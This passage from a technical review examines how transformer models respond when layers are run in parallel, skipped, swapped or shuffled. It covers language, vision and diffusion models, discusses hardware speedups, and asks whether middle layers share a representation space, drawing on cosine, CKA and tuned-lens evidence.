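| | 19–58, fours | 30 | 69.3 | 52.0 | 48.3% |

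The average covers ten benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. In every row, latency falls by almost the same percentage as the number of sequential steps. Scores on some benchmarks fall by more than the average, though. With layers run in pairs, LLaMA-33B loses 2.5 points on average but 7.7 on MMLU.

Groups of four do slightly better than pairs in the two larger models, but they also begin later in the network, which would explain the difference. Zou and colleagues varied the starting layer in LLaMA-7B while keeping pairs and ending at layer 30. Each earlier pair they added lowered the average score by more than the previous one did. Moving the start from layer 17 to 15 lowered it by 0.2 points, and moving it on to 13, 11 and 9 lowered it by another 0.5, 1.2 and 1.4 points. Also pairing the last two layers of the network lowered the score by only 0.4 points. So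 the final layers of this model can apparently run in parallel without much harm, even though they were sensitive when given a much earlier layer's input.

Zou and colleagues also fine-tuned the rearranged models with LoRA and report that training on half a billion tokens nearly restored the original performance. It is unclear from the results table whether the scores were measured before or after fine-tuning, so a rearranged model without fine-tuning might do worse than the table suggests.

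### Layer Parallelism

Calvo González and colleagues' own method, Layer Parallelism, always groups layers in pairs. It departs from a plain parallel run to suit the hardware. For two layers with attention components A₁ and A₂ and MLPs F₁ and F₂, it computes

x′ = x + A₁(x) + A₂(x)

y = x′ + F₁(x′) + F₂(x′).

Both MLPs therefore receive both attention outputs. The second MLP normally receives the first layer's attention output, so this restores the same connection as bypassing in CQIL. But the first MLP now also receives the second layer's attention output, which never happened in training. The two MLPs also share one normalization, which uses the average of the two layers' learned scales. This gave better perplexity than keeping the normalizations separate. Averaging the scales changes a few weights, but involves no training.

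The scores below are percentages, and the average covers seven benchmarks.

| Model | Layers paired | Sequential steps | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 32 | 45.8 | 78.2 | 65.2 |
| | 14 | 25 | 45.3 | 76.7 | 63.9 |
| | 16 | 24 | 40.8 | 75.8 | 62.5 |
| | 18 | 23 | 35.2 | 73.7 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 28 | 56.1 | 75.6 | 65.1 |
| | 10 | 23 | 54.8 | 73.0 | 62.8 |
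| | 12 | 22 | 46.9 | 71.9 | 60.6 |
| | 14 | 21 | 38.9 | 68.5 | 56.9 |

Cutting Llama 2 7B from 32 steps to 25 makes it generate tokens up to 1.29 times as fast, measured at the longest sequence length. Llama 3.2 3B reaches 1.22 times when cut from 28 steps to 23. These speedups almost exactly match the ratios of old to new step counts (1.28 and 1.22).

As more layers run in parallel, MMLU scores hold up well until a certain point and then drop sharply, while HellaSwag scores decline slowly. Adding one pair to the ten parallel layers of Llama 3.2 3B lowers MMLU by 7.9 points and HellaSwag by 1.1. Calvo González and colleagues attribute the MMLU drop to the benchmark's difficulty, but the answer format could also be the cause. In the usual evaluation, the model must pick the letter of the right option on MMLU, while HellaSwag is scored by comparing the probabilities of whole endings. If a few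 middle layers connect an answer with its letter, disrupting them would lower MMLU scores even if the model still knew the answer. Scoring MMLU on the text of the answers instead would test this.

Fine-tuning only the 12 paired layers of Llama 3.2 3B on general text raised its MMLU score from 46.9% to 53.0% after 8,192 steps, about two thirds of the way back to the 56.1% it scored before pairing. Further training didn't help. At least on MMLU, pairing ten layers instead of 12 works better than fine-tuning, since it gives 54.8% without any further training and is only slightly slower.

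They also report that a Llama 2 7B with parallel layers is faster than an ordinary Llama 3.2 3B and has lower perplexity. The speed comparison is fair, but the two models use different tokenizers, so their perplexities per token aren't comparable.

### Why the speed depends on the hardware

Running layers in parallel takes the same amount of arithmetic as running them in sequence, and it still requires all of the model's weights. It saves time only if processors would otherwise be idle.

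Running layers in parallel may not save any time on a single GPU. Calvo González and colleagues explain that one layer of a large model can already keep a GPU fully busy, leaving no capacity to run a second layer at the same time. Memory bandwidth can also be the bottleneck. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 2 7B takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, and an A100, the GPU used in both studies, reads about two terabytes per second. When generating text for one user, the GPU has to read nearly all the weights for each token, which takes about 7 milliseconds with or without parallel layers. Sun and colleagues estimate that running about half of Llama 2 7B's layers in parallel should halve its latency, given enough memory to run them simultaneously. But they didn't measure this, and having enough memory won't produce that speedup if the processor is already busy.

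The usual way to speed up a model with several GPUs is tensor parallelism, which splits the weight matrices inside each layer between them. The GPUs then have to exchange and add up their partial results twice per layer, once after the attention component and once after the MLP. *Parallel Track Transformers* (2026) describes these exchanges as a potential bottleneck for larger models. Layer Parallelism gives each GPU one layer of a pair, so two layers need two exchanges instead of four. Pairing 14 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B reduces the total from 64 to 50. This reduction probably accounts for a large part of the speed-up, since each GPU still does about as much arithmetic as before.

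The two groups' headline figures aren't comparable because their baselines differ. Calvo González and colleagues compare two GPUs running parallel layers with the same two GPUs running ordinary tensor parallelism. Zou and colleagues' 48.3% is for four GPUs, apparently compared with the original model on one. In their separate test with LLaMA-13B, CQIL reduced latency at every batch size (the number of texts the model processes at once), while tensor parallelism helped little with small batches. That result depends on the tensor-parallel software they chose. CQIL also leaves all but one GPU idle while the ungrouped layers run, and Zou and colleagues suggest using tensor parallelism for those layers.

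The speed of the connections between GPUs would also affect these results. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) lists communication, sequence length, batch size and model architecture among the factors that determine the fastest way to divide a model. *Scaling LLM Inference via Parallelism* (2026) finds that the best choice also depends on whether the first token or the later ones matter more. With eight GPUs, giving each one its own stretch of layers produces the first token soonest but later tokens more slowly. So a speed-up measured on two A100s with one text at a time may not carry over to a busy server, where an operator could also use the second GPU to run another copy of the model and serve more people.

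Skipping layers, by contrast, helps even on one GPU. Removing seven layers from Llama 2 7B would free about 2.8 gigabytes and cut the arithmetic by roughly a fifth, but it would reduce quality more than running them in parallel. CQIL leaves the total arithmetic unchanged, so Zou and colleagues don't expect it to save electricity.

Some newer work builds parallelism into the architecture instead of imposing it on a trained model. *Parallel Track Transformers* proposes a design with less synchronization between GPUs. *Parallel Loop Transformer for Efficient Test-Time Computation Scaling* (2025), from ByteDance, takes a model that applies the same layers several times and runs different passes for different tokens at once. It reports nearly the accuracy of an ordinary looped model with almost no extra delay. Each pass still builds on an earlier one, whereas layers run in parallel in a frozen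 Llama 2 lose input they had throughout training.

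## Vision transformers compared with language models

All the models discussed so far process text, except the 2016 residual networks and the table classifier TabPFN-3. Vision transformers use the same kind of layer on images, so they can help show whether tolerance of skipping and reordering comes from the architecture or from something particular to language.

A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token with a learned linear map. A 384×384-pixel image gives 576 patches of 16×16 pixels. The model adds one extra token, the class token, which starts out the same for every image. Each token can attend to all the others, whereas a token in a GPT-style model can attend only to itself and earlier ones. After the last layer, a classifier uses the class token (or, in some models, an average over all tokens) to assign one label to the whole image.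 ViT-Base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the same as BERT-base, which also attends in both directions and classifies from a class token. ViT-Large has 24 layers.

### Skipping layers, attention or MLPs

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, removed parts of trained ViT-Base and ViT-Large models without retraining them. They skipped one layer at a time, or only that layer's attention or MLP. Each model had been pre-trained on one of three datasets and then fine-tuned on ILSVRC-2012, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy of the intact models with 16-pixel patches.

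| Pre-training data | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC-2012, about 1.3 million images | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-21k, about 12.8 million images | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| JFT-300M, about 300 million images | 84.1% | 87.1% |

Skipping the first layer substantially reduced the vision model's accuracy, but skipping any other single layer did not. The paper plots these accuracies without printing the numbers, so it is hard to know how small the other losses were. Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model Pythia 6.9B. Finding it in a vision model too counts against explanations that apply only to text, such as the joining of word pieces.

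Bhojanapalli and colleagues then removed random sets of layers, always keeping the first, and tried 25 sets for each number of layers removed. Accuracy fell gradually, and ViT-Large lost less than ViT-Base. However, dropping six layers removes half of ViT-Base but only a quarter of ViT-Large.

Models pre-trained on more data tolerated layer removal less well, perhaps because they make fuller use of their layers. The accuracies of the intact models support this explanation. With 1.3 million pre-training images, ViT-Large is slightly less accurate than ViT-Base, so its extra size brings no benefit and it isn't surprising that it can lose some layers. With 300 million images, ViT-Large is three points more accurate than ViT-Base. Tolerance to skipping therefore depends on training data as well as architecture, which complicates comparisons between vision and language models.

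The clearest difference from language models is that removing MLPs from these ViTs did less harm than removing the same number of attention components, although an MLP has about twice as many weights. In Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, removing attention did less harm. Bhojanapalli and colleagues noticed this contrast and report that removing attention also did less harm in their own language experiments. Their ViT result fits the later finding that removing eight MLPs from DINOv2 made it slightly more accurate on average.

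The class token may be part of the reason. It can collect information about the image only through attention, since an MLP processes each token separately. In the later layers, the patch vectors change little while the class token changes rapidly. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also blocked all attention between patches in the last few layers, leaving only attention between the patches and the class token, and accuracy barely fell. The same change in the first few layers reduced accuracy severely. So late attention seems to matter mainly for moving information into the class token. A direct test would be to block only that transfer and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from skipping the whole attention component. Running the original test on BERT would also help, because BERT has a class token but processes text.

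Skipping only the attention or only the MLP in a layer did less harm than skipping the whole layer, which Bhojanapalli and colleagues take as a sign that the two parts depend little on each other. The result gives this some support, because an MLP that relied heavily on its layer's attention could do more harm running without it than being skipped too. But removing less of a network usually does less harm anyway. A better test would compare the damage from skipping a layer with the sum of the damage from skipping each part alone.

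They ran no swap or reordering test at all. This matters because, in the first version of their paper, Lad and colleagues report that swapping neighbouring layers does less harm than skipping one, and then write that "these results match similar experiments performed on vision transformers", citing Bhojanapalli and colleagues. The citation supports the claim that middle layers are easy to skip. It doesn't support the comparison between swaps and skips. (Andreas Veit, who led the swap experiments on residual networks in 2016, is also an author of the vision transformer paper, which may explain the mix-up.)

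### Running all the layers in random order

An ordinary vision transformer can't classify images when all its layers run in random order. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LayerShuffle*, tested this with ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches) and DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but was trained partly to imitate a convolutional network. They then fine-tuned both models for up to 20 epochs on ImageNet, or 100 on the smaller CIFAR-100, with a new random layer order for every batch. Each accuracy below is an average over five fine-tuned models.

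| Model and fine-tuning | ImageNet: trained order | ImageNet: random order | CIFAR-100: trained order | CIFAR-100: random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, fixed order | 82.6% | 0.13% | 89.6% | 0.64% |
| ViT-B/16, random order | 75.2% | 62.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% |
| ViT-B/16, random order, position given | 75.3% | 63.6% | 62.0% | 55.5% |
| ViT-B/16, random order, position predicted | 74.4% | 61.2% | 60.9% | 53.5% |
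| DeiT-B, fixed order | 81.2% | 0.12% | 87.3% | 0.53% |
| DeiT-B, random order | 76.6% | 66.6% | 75.0% | 65.0% |
| DeiT-B, random order, position given | 76.2% | 65.9% | 72.1% | 64.3% |
| DeiT-B, random order, position predicted | 75.1% | 64.5% | 66.9% | 58.8% |

Without random-order training, shuffling the layers reduces accuracy on ImageNet to roughly 0.1%, about the same as guessing. On CIFAR-100, the models oddly do worse than the 1% expected from guessing. Llama 2's decline was much more gradual, but those experiments left the outer layers in place, while this one could move every layer. A random order of 12 layers keeps the first layer first only one time in 12.

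Moving the first layer may be only part of the problem, though. Freiberger and colleagues write that they changed the order for every forward pass. If so, the orders that kept the first layer in place can't have averaged much more than 12 × 0.13%, or 1.6%, so shuffling the other 11 layers must be very damaging too. But they mention "5 random permutations" when explaining another result. If they used only five orders, there is a 65% chance that none kept the first layer in place, which would leave the effect of shuffling only the others unknown. Shuffling only the ten middle layers would settle this.

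Training with random layer orders lowers ImageNet accuracy in the normal layer order by 7.4 percentage points for ViT-B/16 and 4.6 for DeiT-B, but raises accuracy in random order by more than 60 points for both. The drop in normal-order accuracy is much larger on CIFAR-100, at 25.2 and 12.3 points. The LoL language models lost little performance by comparison, but their task was easier because their router could avoid orders that worked badly, while a LayerShuffle model has to handle any order.

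In the basic method, a layer can infer its position only from its input. One variant learns a vector of 32 numbers for each position, attaches the vector for the layer's current position to every token, and uses a small network to bring the result back to the normal width. With layers in random order, this raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 points and lowered DeiT-B's by 0.7, so the explicit position signal made little difference.

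The other variant adds a small classifier that predicts a layer's position from its output, without giving the layer that position. It trains the whole network to make the prediction easier. The classifier is right 99.99% of the time, and Freiberger and colleagues conclude that a layer's input contains enough information to identify its position. However, this training rewards each layer for leaving a trace of its position that the next layer can use, so the result doesn't show that the basic models contain such a clear signal. A better test would be to freeze a basic LayerShuffle model and train only the classifiers.

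The trained layers adapt to where they run. Freiberger and colleagues measured how much each one added to the class token and found that layers often contributed more when they ran near their original position than far from it. The model may therefore tolerate a bad order partly because misplaced layers contribute less, which is close to skipping them.

Training a model with skipped layers isn't enough to make it tolerate reordering, however. Freiberger and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with LayerDrop, which skips each layer with 20% probability during training. When they ran nine of its 12 layers in the trained order, accuracy stayed at around 70–80%, slightly higher than that of a LayerShuffle model with nine layers. The LayerDrop model failed when its layers ran in random order, regardless of how many were used.

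### Replacing layers within and between phases

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, divided vision transformers into phases, which are runs of neighbouring layers with similar residual-stream vectors. They then put layers in other layers' positions in DINOv2-B. Using a layer from the same phase preserved accuracy, while using one from another phase made the model collapse. They call this swapping, but their description fits replacement better.

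This could mean that layers in the same phase do similar work. But layers in different phases are usually further apart, so distance alone might explain the difference. Comparing equally distant pairs within a phase and across a phase boundary would separate these explanations. A comparison with skipping the layer entirely would also help, since in GPT-2-Medium a copied layer did no better than a skip.

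Jacobs and colleagues also trained a few layers, each run several times in a row, to imitate a whole network. Two such layers recovered 96% of DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy, and three recovered 98%. In Llama 2, filling the middle with copies of one layer quickly reduced scores to chance. The results are compatible because the copied Llama 2 layer kept its old weights, while the vision layers were trained to reproduce the network's vectors at every depth. A small set of functions can apparently replace many layers even when none of the original layers could replace the others.

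The same paper has the best evidence that training affects this kind of redundancy. Jacobs and colleagues trained ViTs on CIFAR-100 with different rates of stochastic depth (random layer dropping). At higher rates, the layers' vectors became more alike, and repeated layers could imitate the network more accurately. They excluded models with rates of 70% or more, which trained abnormally. They didn't report skipping or swapping layers in any of the CIFAR-100 models, but those tests would be easy to run.

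### Training a vision transformer with parallel layers

In *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022), Touvron, Cord and colleagues trained ViTs with pairs of layers running in parallel from the start. Layer Parallelism later applied the same arrangement to Llama models that were already trained.

Touvron and colleagues justify running layers in parallel pairs by assuming that each component's update is small enough to make the cross terms negligible. They compared 36 layers in sequence with 36 layers arranged in 18 parallel pairs. Some runs used LayerScale, which multiplies each update by learned factors and makes deep networks easier to train.

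| Training | 36 layers in sequence | 18 parallel pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 epochs | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| 300 epochs, LayerScale | 83.9% | 83.8% |
| 400 epochs | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| 400 epochs, LayerScale | 84.1% | 84.1% |

These are ImageNet accuracies from single training runs. The only sizeable gap, 0.4 points in favour of the parallel model, disappears with longer training or LayerScale. This fits the paper's explanation that parallel models gain mainly from being easier to train. In smaller models with 24 layers in total, the sequential version did better, and groups larger than two generally did not improve accuracy further.

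A vision transformer can learn to do without half of its sequential steps. This doesn't show that the cross terms are negligible in a model trained in sequence, because the parallel layers could adjust throughout training. Running pairs of layers in parallel in the trained 36-layer model, with no further training, would test this directly and give a proper comparison with Llama 2.

The speed results support the earlier point about idle hardware. On a V100 GPU, running the branches of the 18-pair model in parallel raised its speed from 42 to 61 images per second when it processed one image at a time. With eight images at a time, running them in parallel lowered the speed from 230 to 211 images per second.

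### Diffusion transformers and models that act

A diffusion transformer generates an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it in each of many steps. The same layers run at every step, with scaling factors that depend on the step, so skipping a layer throughout removes its update dozens of times per image. Later steps might correct the resulting errors or make them worse.

FLUX.1-dev, an open-weight image generator, has 57 layers. The first 19 use separate weights for text and image tokens, and the other 38 use shared weights. For their 2025 method Stable Flow, Avrahami and colleagues skipped layers one at a time and measured how much the image changed. According to *DiFuse* (2026), they identified ten layers as vital: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. These include layers at both ends of the network and the last two before the switch to shared weights. Many language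 models are also fragile at both ends, but layers 17 and 18 may be vital because of the switch, which language models don't have.

An image can change a lot without getting worse, for example if a dog faces left instead of right. Tokhchukov, Mirzoeva and colleagues (2026) therefore measured image quality in *Calibri*. They skipped each FLUX layer in turn on 64 prompts with five random seeds and scored the images with ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. Skipping some layers raised the score.

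They also multiplied each layer's update by six factors between 0 and 1.5, and found that every layer had some factor that beat the original. Much of this could be luck, because even if the factors made no difference and their errors were independent, the best of six would beat the original six times out of seven. Tokhchukov and colleagues later ran a more convincing test, in which they tuned the scaling factors together and then tested FLUX on separate prompts. People preferred the tuned version 51.9% of the time and the original 40.8%, so training had evidently not set the updates to the sizes that give the results people like best.

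Other diffusion models look less tolerant. *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that skipping a single layer without fine-tuning often does severe damage, and that skipping an early one is catastrophic. The paper measures damage with CMMD, a distance between two sets of images. Skipping a layer gave an average CMMD of 1.18 with a spread of 3.36, so a few layers must account for much of the average. Compressing a layer's weight matrices instead gave an average of 0.23.

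*Vitality-Aware Compression for Efficient Image-to-Shape Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also finds that early layers matter most, in a model that turns a picture into a 3D shape. Like FLUX, this model has two types of layer. The first seven layers of each type are vital, and altering them deforms the shape or spoils its details, while altering later ones makes no major difference. If the two types run one after the other, as in FLUX, some of the vital layers are in the middle of the network.

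*Shallow-π* (2026) skipped single layers in a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, and measured how often the robot completed its tasks. Layers 1 and 2 have more similar features than layers 16 and 17, yet skipping a layer from the early pair reduced success much more. Feature similarity can therefore be a very poor guide to which layers to skip in this model, as Block Influence was in Llama-3.1-8B.

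Experiments on "layer skipping" in vision-language models, which take images and text as input, often don't test whether the model needs a particular layer. In *Skip-It?* (2025), the image tokens enter the network late or leave it early, while the text tokens still pass through every layer. This tests how long the model needs to process the image.

### Comparing the same intervention across models

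The table includes only frozen models, apart from the vision transformers with parallel layers.

| Intervention | Vision transformers | Language models | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip one layer | Only the first is indispensable | Only the first stands out in Pythia 6.9B; layer 6 also matters a lot in Qwen3-8B | Task and metric: one label per image, against loss on every token |
| Skip attention or MLPs | Attention matters more | MLPs matter more | Architecture and task: a class token gathers information for one label |
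| Swap neighbours | Not tested in these studies | Mild in the middle, and milder than a skip | No comparison possible |
| Replace a layer | Works within a phase in DINOv2-B | Negligible effect for most neighbours in Llama-3.1-8B, but for none in Qwen3-8B | Metric: accuracy, against KL divergence |
| Shuffle all layers | ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B fall to guessing | The median BERT-base model falls to guessing | Task: 1,000 image classes, against three relations between sentences |
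| Shuffle or reverse the middle | Not tested in these studies | Gradual decline in Llama 2 | No comparison possible |
| Run layers in parallel | Works when trained that way | Works for many pairs in frozen Llama models | Training |

The most closely matched experiments are the full shuffles of ViT-B/16 and BERT-base. In both, the researchers also measured accuracy with the weights frozen. The main architectural difference is that BERT normalizes after each residual addition, while ViT normalizes before each component. Both models fall to about the level of guessing, so the test can't show which tolerates shuffling better. Zhao and colleagues also shuffled BERT with some layers held in place, and running the same partial shuffles on ViT-B/16 would allow a more informative comparison.

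For most other interventions, the metric is the biggest obstacle to comparison. If skipping a layer changes a classifier's probabilities for two labels from 95% and 5% to 60% and 40%, accuracy stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.33 nats, more than three times Garcia's threshold for a meaningful difference. A vision model judged by accuracy can therefore look much more robust than a language model whose predictions changed just as much. Researchers could put the two on the same scale by reporting the KL divergence between the label probabilities before and after each intervention, along with top-1 agreement.

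That would still leave differences in training. Touvron and colleagues use stochastic depth at a rate of 40% for their standard ViT-Large and none for their smallest model, while developers of large language models now rarely drop layers during training. A vision model may tolerate skips because layers were randomly dropped during its training. An experiment could swap neighbouring layers in each of the models that Jacobs and colleagues trained at different rates, with a matching skip for every swap. This would show how much of the tolerance comes from random dropping and supply the swap test that Bhojanapalli and colleagues didn't run.

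## Do the middle layers share a representation space?

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of Llama 2 "seem to share a common representation space", meaning that the vectors these layers output all hold information in the same form. Whether that is right depends on how strictly "the same form" is interpreted.

### A weak sense and a strong sense

The argument runs roughly as follows:

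1. A layer can use only input in the form it received during training.
2. Middle layers still work on one another's outputs. Layer 6 of Llama 2 7B, for example, copes with layer 4's output in place of layer 5's.
3. So the outputs of the middle layers share a form.

Middle layers share a representation space in a weak sense if each layer still makes a useful update when given input from a different depth than usual. They share one in a strong sense if a direction in the residual stream has the same meaning at every depth, so that a direction representing "plural" after layer 8 also represents "plural" after layer 20. Only the strong sense would let a researcher find a feature's direction at one depth and rely on it at another.

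A successful swap can't establish the strong sense, because the weak sense can hold without it. Suppose the residual stream has four numbers. Layer f reads the first and writes to the second, while layer g reads the third and writes to the fourth. Neither layer can use anything the other writes, so the two commute exactly and each works perfectly on the other's output. They might even record the same fact in opposite ways, with a positive number for "plural" in one and a negative number in the other.

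The weak sense also comes in degrees, because a layer's update can stay partly useful on unfamiliar input.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is too strict, because neural networks often handle input that differs from their training data, and a layer that uses only a few directions of its input is unaffected by changes in the others. A safer version is that a layer works well only when the part of the input it uses is close to what it received in training. This makes the conclusion less interesting, since the middle layers' outputs may be close simply because each layer changes its input so little.

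Shuffling Llama 2's middle layers does less damage than skipping them, so their updates must still help when the layers run out of order. This addresses a different weakness in the second premise, which is that a layer could run harmlessly on unfamiliar input without contributing anything useful.

This doesn't show that the layers use one another's outputs. In Calvo González and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, running middle layers in parallel hurt performance about as much as shuffling a similar span, although parallel layers receive nothing from one another. Much of the middle layers' useful work must therefore depend on what the residual stream contained before the span, and "working on one another's outputs" may largely mean that those outputs don't disrupt them.

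### What the cosine matrices show

Sun and colleagues also compared the residual stream directly across layers, computing the average cosine similarity between its vectors after each pair of layers. In Llama 2, the middle layers form one large group with high similarity, in which even the fourth layer from the bottom resembles the fourth from the top. The beginning and ending layers form small separate groups. Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters also divide into beginning, middle and ending groups, and the boundaries are clear even at 70 million parameters.

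"Transformer Layers as Painters" acknowledges that high similarity between layers only suggests a shared space, and that low similarity is better evidence against one. It argues that the middle layers do share a space because the groups of similar layers in Llama 2 7B match the layers that do and don't tolerate skips and swaps.

Cosine similarity between layers can be high simply because each layer's update is small relative to the residual stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and each of the next ten layers adds an update of length 1, perpendicular to the stream and to all the other updates. The cosine between the stream before and after these layers is 10/√110, or about 0.95. It would be the same whatever the updates encoded, because the old content dominates both vectors.

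It is more informative to compare the updates themselves. Aubry and colleagues measured how straight a path the residual stream takes through more than 30 language models. They rescaled every update to length 1, added the updates up and divided the number of layers by the length of the total. A perfectly straight path scores 1, while L perpendicular updates score √L. Trained models averaged 4.25 and untrained ones 6.54. In a 32-layer model, a score of 4.25 would mean that the updates of two layers have an average cosine of only about 0.025. The layers mostly write in different directions, even though the streams they write to look alike. (This isn't evidence against a shared form, since two layers can write different things in the same code.)

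A few huge coordinates can also dominate the cosine. For example, if two vectors of 4,096 numbers share one entry of 2,000, and their other entries are unrelated and have a typical size of 0.2, their cosine is 0.99996. Without the shared entry, it would be close to zero.

Llama 2 has massive activations of about this size, but only at a few tokens. If two tokens in a 100-token text have them, they can raise an average of per-token cosines by at most about 0.02. But joining all the tokens' vectors and computing one cosine per text gives 0.998 even when everything else is unrelated. Sun and colleagues' description fits either method.

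The positions of the groups suggest that massive activations influence the grouping. The early boundaries in Llama 2 lie close to the layers that create these activations, and the ending groups begin about where late layers cancel them. If the activations shape the groups, the match between the matrix and the skipping results is weaker support than it seems, because skipping the layer that creates them could also make the early layers look fragile.

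The single ending layer in every Pythia model could have an even simpler cause. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to run these models, returns the last layer's vectors after the final normalization but the other layers' vectors before it. If the matrices came from these outputs, the last layer would look different from the others at every model size.

Vectors for unrelated ordinary tokens often point in broadly similar directions too, so a cosine of 0.9 between two layers may not be far above the background level. When Zhao and colleagues measured how linear BERT's components are, they corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine of random token pairs, c, and dividing by 1 − c. With a background of 0.8, a raw cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.5. The same correction would make the layer matrices easier to interpret.

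### Blocks under centred kernel alignment

Lad and colleagues compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which asks whether two layers agree about which texts are similar to each other. Let each row of a matrix X be one layer's vector for one text, let Y hold another layer's vectors for the same texts, and subtract the average from every column. In its common linear form,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

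where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two layers arrange the texts in the same geometric pattern.

They used the last token of texts from the Pile, in batches of 128, and an unbiased version of the measure. The bias correction is important because the plain formula gives about 0.93 instead of 0 for two unrelated sets of 128 random vectors with 1,600 numbers each, the length of GPT-2 XL's vectors.

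GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B show blocks of similar neighbouring layers, and other models show comparable patterns. Lad and colleagues say that the blocks reflect the models' robustness to skips and swaps, and that neighbouring layers share a "computation motif". But CKA compares the vectors that layers pass on rather than what the layers compute, so five layers that added nothing to those vectors would also form a perfect block.

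CKA is also the wrong measure for the strong sense of a shared space, because it ignores rotations. If you reverse the order of the 1,600 numbers in every vector, the CKA between the original and reversed vectors is exactly 1, but the next layer would receive scrambled input. Layers can therefore form a block of high CKA similarity even if each one encodes information differently.

### How the tuned lens shows drift

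A simple test of the strong sense is to apply the model's own unembedding to the residual stream halfway through the network, skipping the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in 2020. If directions keep their meaning all the way to the output, it should give rough but sensible predictions.

The logit lens works for GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues report that it fails on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction is often the current input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also systematically favours some tokens. Averaged over many positions, its predictions differ from the final ones by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence in most layers. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

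Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adds a learned translation for each layer. For a vector x after layer ℓ, it computes

prediction = unembed(normalize(A_ℓ x + b_ℓ)),

and they train the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to match the model's final prediction, leaving the model itself frozen. The tuned lens predicts much better than the logit lens. So the middle layers' vectors contain a good deal of information about the next token, but not in the form that the unembedding needs.

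This doesn't prove that the form changes, because the translator also has to approximate what the layers it bypasses would compute. If later layers usually turn "capital of France" into "Paris", a translator can learn part of that step, and it would have to do so even if every direction kept its meaning. Finding an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) between layers is also a weak test of their similarity. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a map was enough to join the first half of one network to the second half of another that was trained separately.

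Their other measurements are better evidence of drift. For Pythia 12B, they computed the covariance matrix of the residual stream at each depth, which describes the directions in which the vectors vary, and compared these matrices between layers. Unlike CKA, this comparison is sensitive to rotation. Two outlier dimensions that appear in layer 4 dominated the result. After they removed these, similarity declined smoothly as the layers got further apart. Pythia 12B is one of the models in which Sun and colleagues found distinct groups, so these two dimensions, out of 5,120, may explain at least some of the sharp early boundary there.

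They also applied the translator trained for one layer to other layers. The extra loss was generally low, especially for nearby layers, and it was higher for pairs of layers whose covariances were less similar (rank correlation −0.78). Nearby layers therefore seem to use nearly the same representation, while distant layers share less of it. Some of the extra loss must have another cause, though, because a translator trained at layer 10 adds updates that a vector at layer 20 already contains.

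These results support a shared space in the weak sense for most of the middle layers. They support the strong sense only approximately, and only between layers that are close together. This difference affects how to interpret a logit lens result from Lad and colleagues. The lens gives very uncertain predictions in the middle layers, which they took as evidence that these layers hold meaningful features the model doesn't yet use for prediction. But the predictions could also be uncertain because the lens decodes those layers incorrectly, so the measurement is worth repeating with a tuned lens.

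Their data could also support a more direct test. They trained a classifier at each layer to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "river bank" and "robbed bank", and accuracy was highest around the middle of the network. Because each layer had its own classifier, these results show where the information is easy to extract but not whether the layers encode it in the same directions. Testing each classifier on the other layers' vectors, after correcting for differences in average and scale, would measure that without requiring the classifier to reproduce the missing layers' computation.

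### Skip connections as the cause

In a network without skip connections, nothing pushes layers to share a representation space. Reordering the numbers in one layer's output and rearranging the next layer's weights to match leaves the network's computation exactly the same, so training doesn't favor using the same order at every depth.

With a skip connection, however, the input x passes the layer unchanged, so a layer would have to erase x and rewrite it to change the order. Keeping one order across all layers is much easier. The representation can still drift gradually. If every update is perpendicular to the stream and a tenth as long, each layer turns the stream by 5.7 degrees, and 16 such turns in the same direction add up to more than 90 degrees.

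Zhao and colleagues' experiments fit this account, since their small convolutional networks tolerated layer swaps only with skip connections. They couldn't run the same comparison on BERT, because training failed to converge when they removed components such as skip connections. Sun and colleagues suggest repeating their tests on transformers without skip connections, but this would face the same obstacle. So the direct evidence about the cause comes from networks without attention that classify handwritten digits.

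Harmless layer swaps do not establish that the layers share a representation space, because the terms common to both orders could be enough to make the swaps harmless.

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, looked more closely at what skip connections do to the blocks of residual image classifiers. They computed each block's Jacobian without its skip connection and compared the leading singular vectors, the input and output directions of its strongest responses. In trained networks, these directions line up across blocks, and each block's input directions also line up with its own output directions. Roughly, the Jacobian of block i is

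J_i ≈ U S_i Uᵀ,

where the columns of U are the shared directions and S_i is a diagonal matrix of strengths. Applying two such blocks in sequence gives

(I + J_i)(I + J_j) ≈ I + J_i + J_j + U S_i S_j Uᵀ.

Diagonal matrices commute, so the result is the same in either order. Here the cross terms needn't be small, because they are equal.

The alignment is absent in untrained networks and develops during training. Randomly dropping blocks with 30% probability during training strengthens it. It is also absent in networks trained without skip connections, although Li and Papyan compared eight-block networks for this test because 16-block versions without skip connections failed to train.

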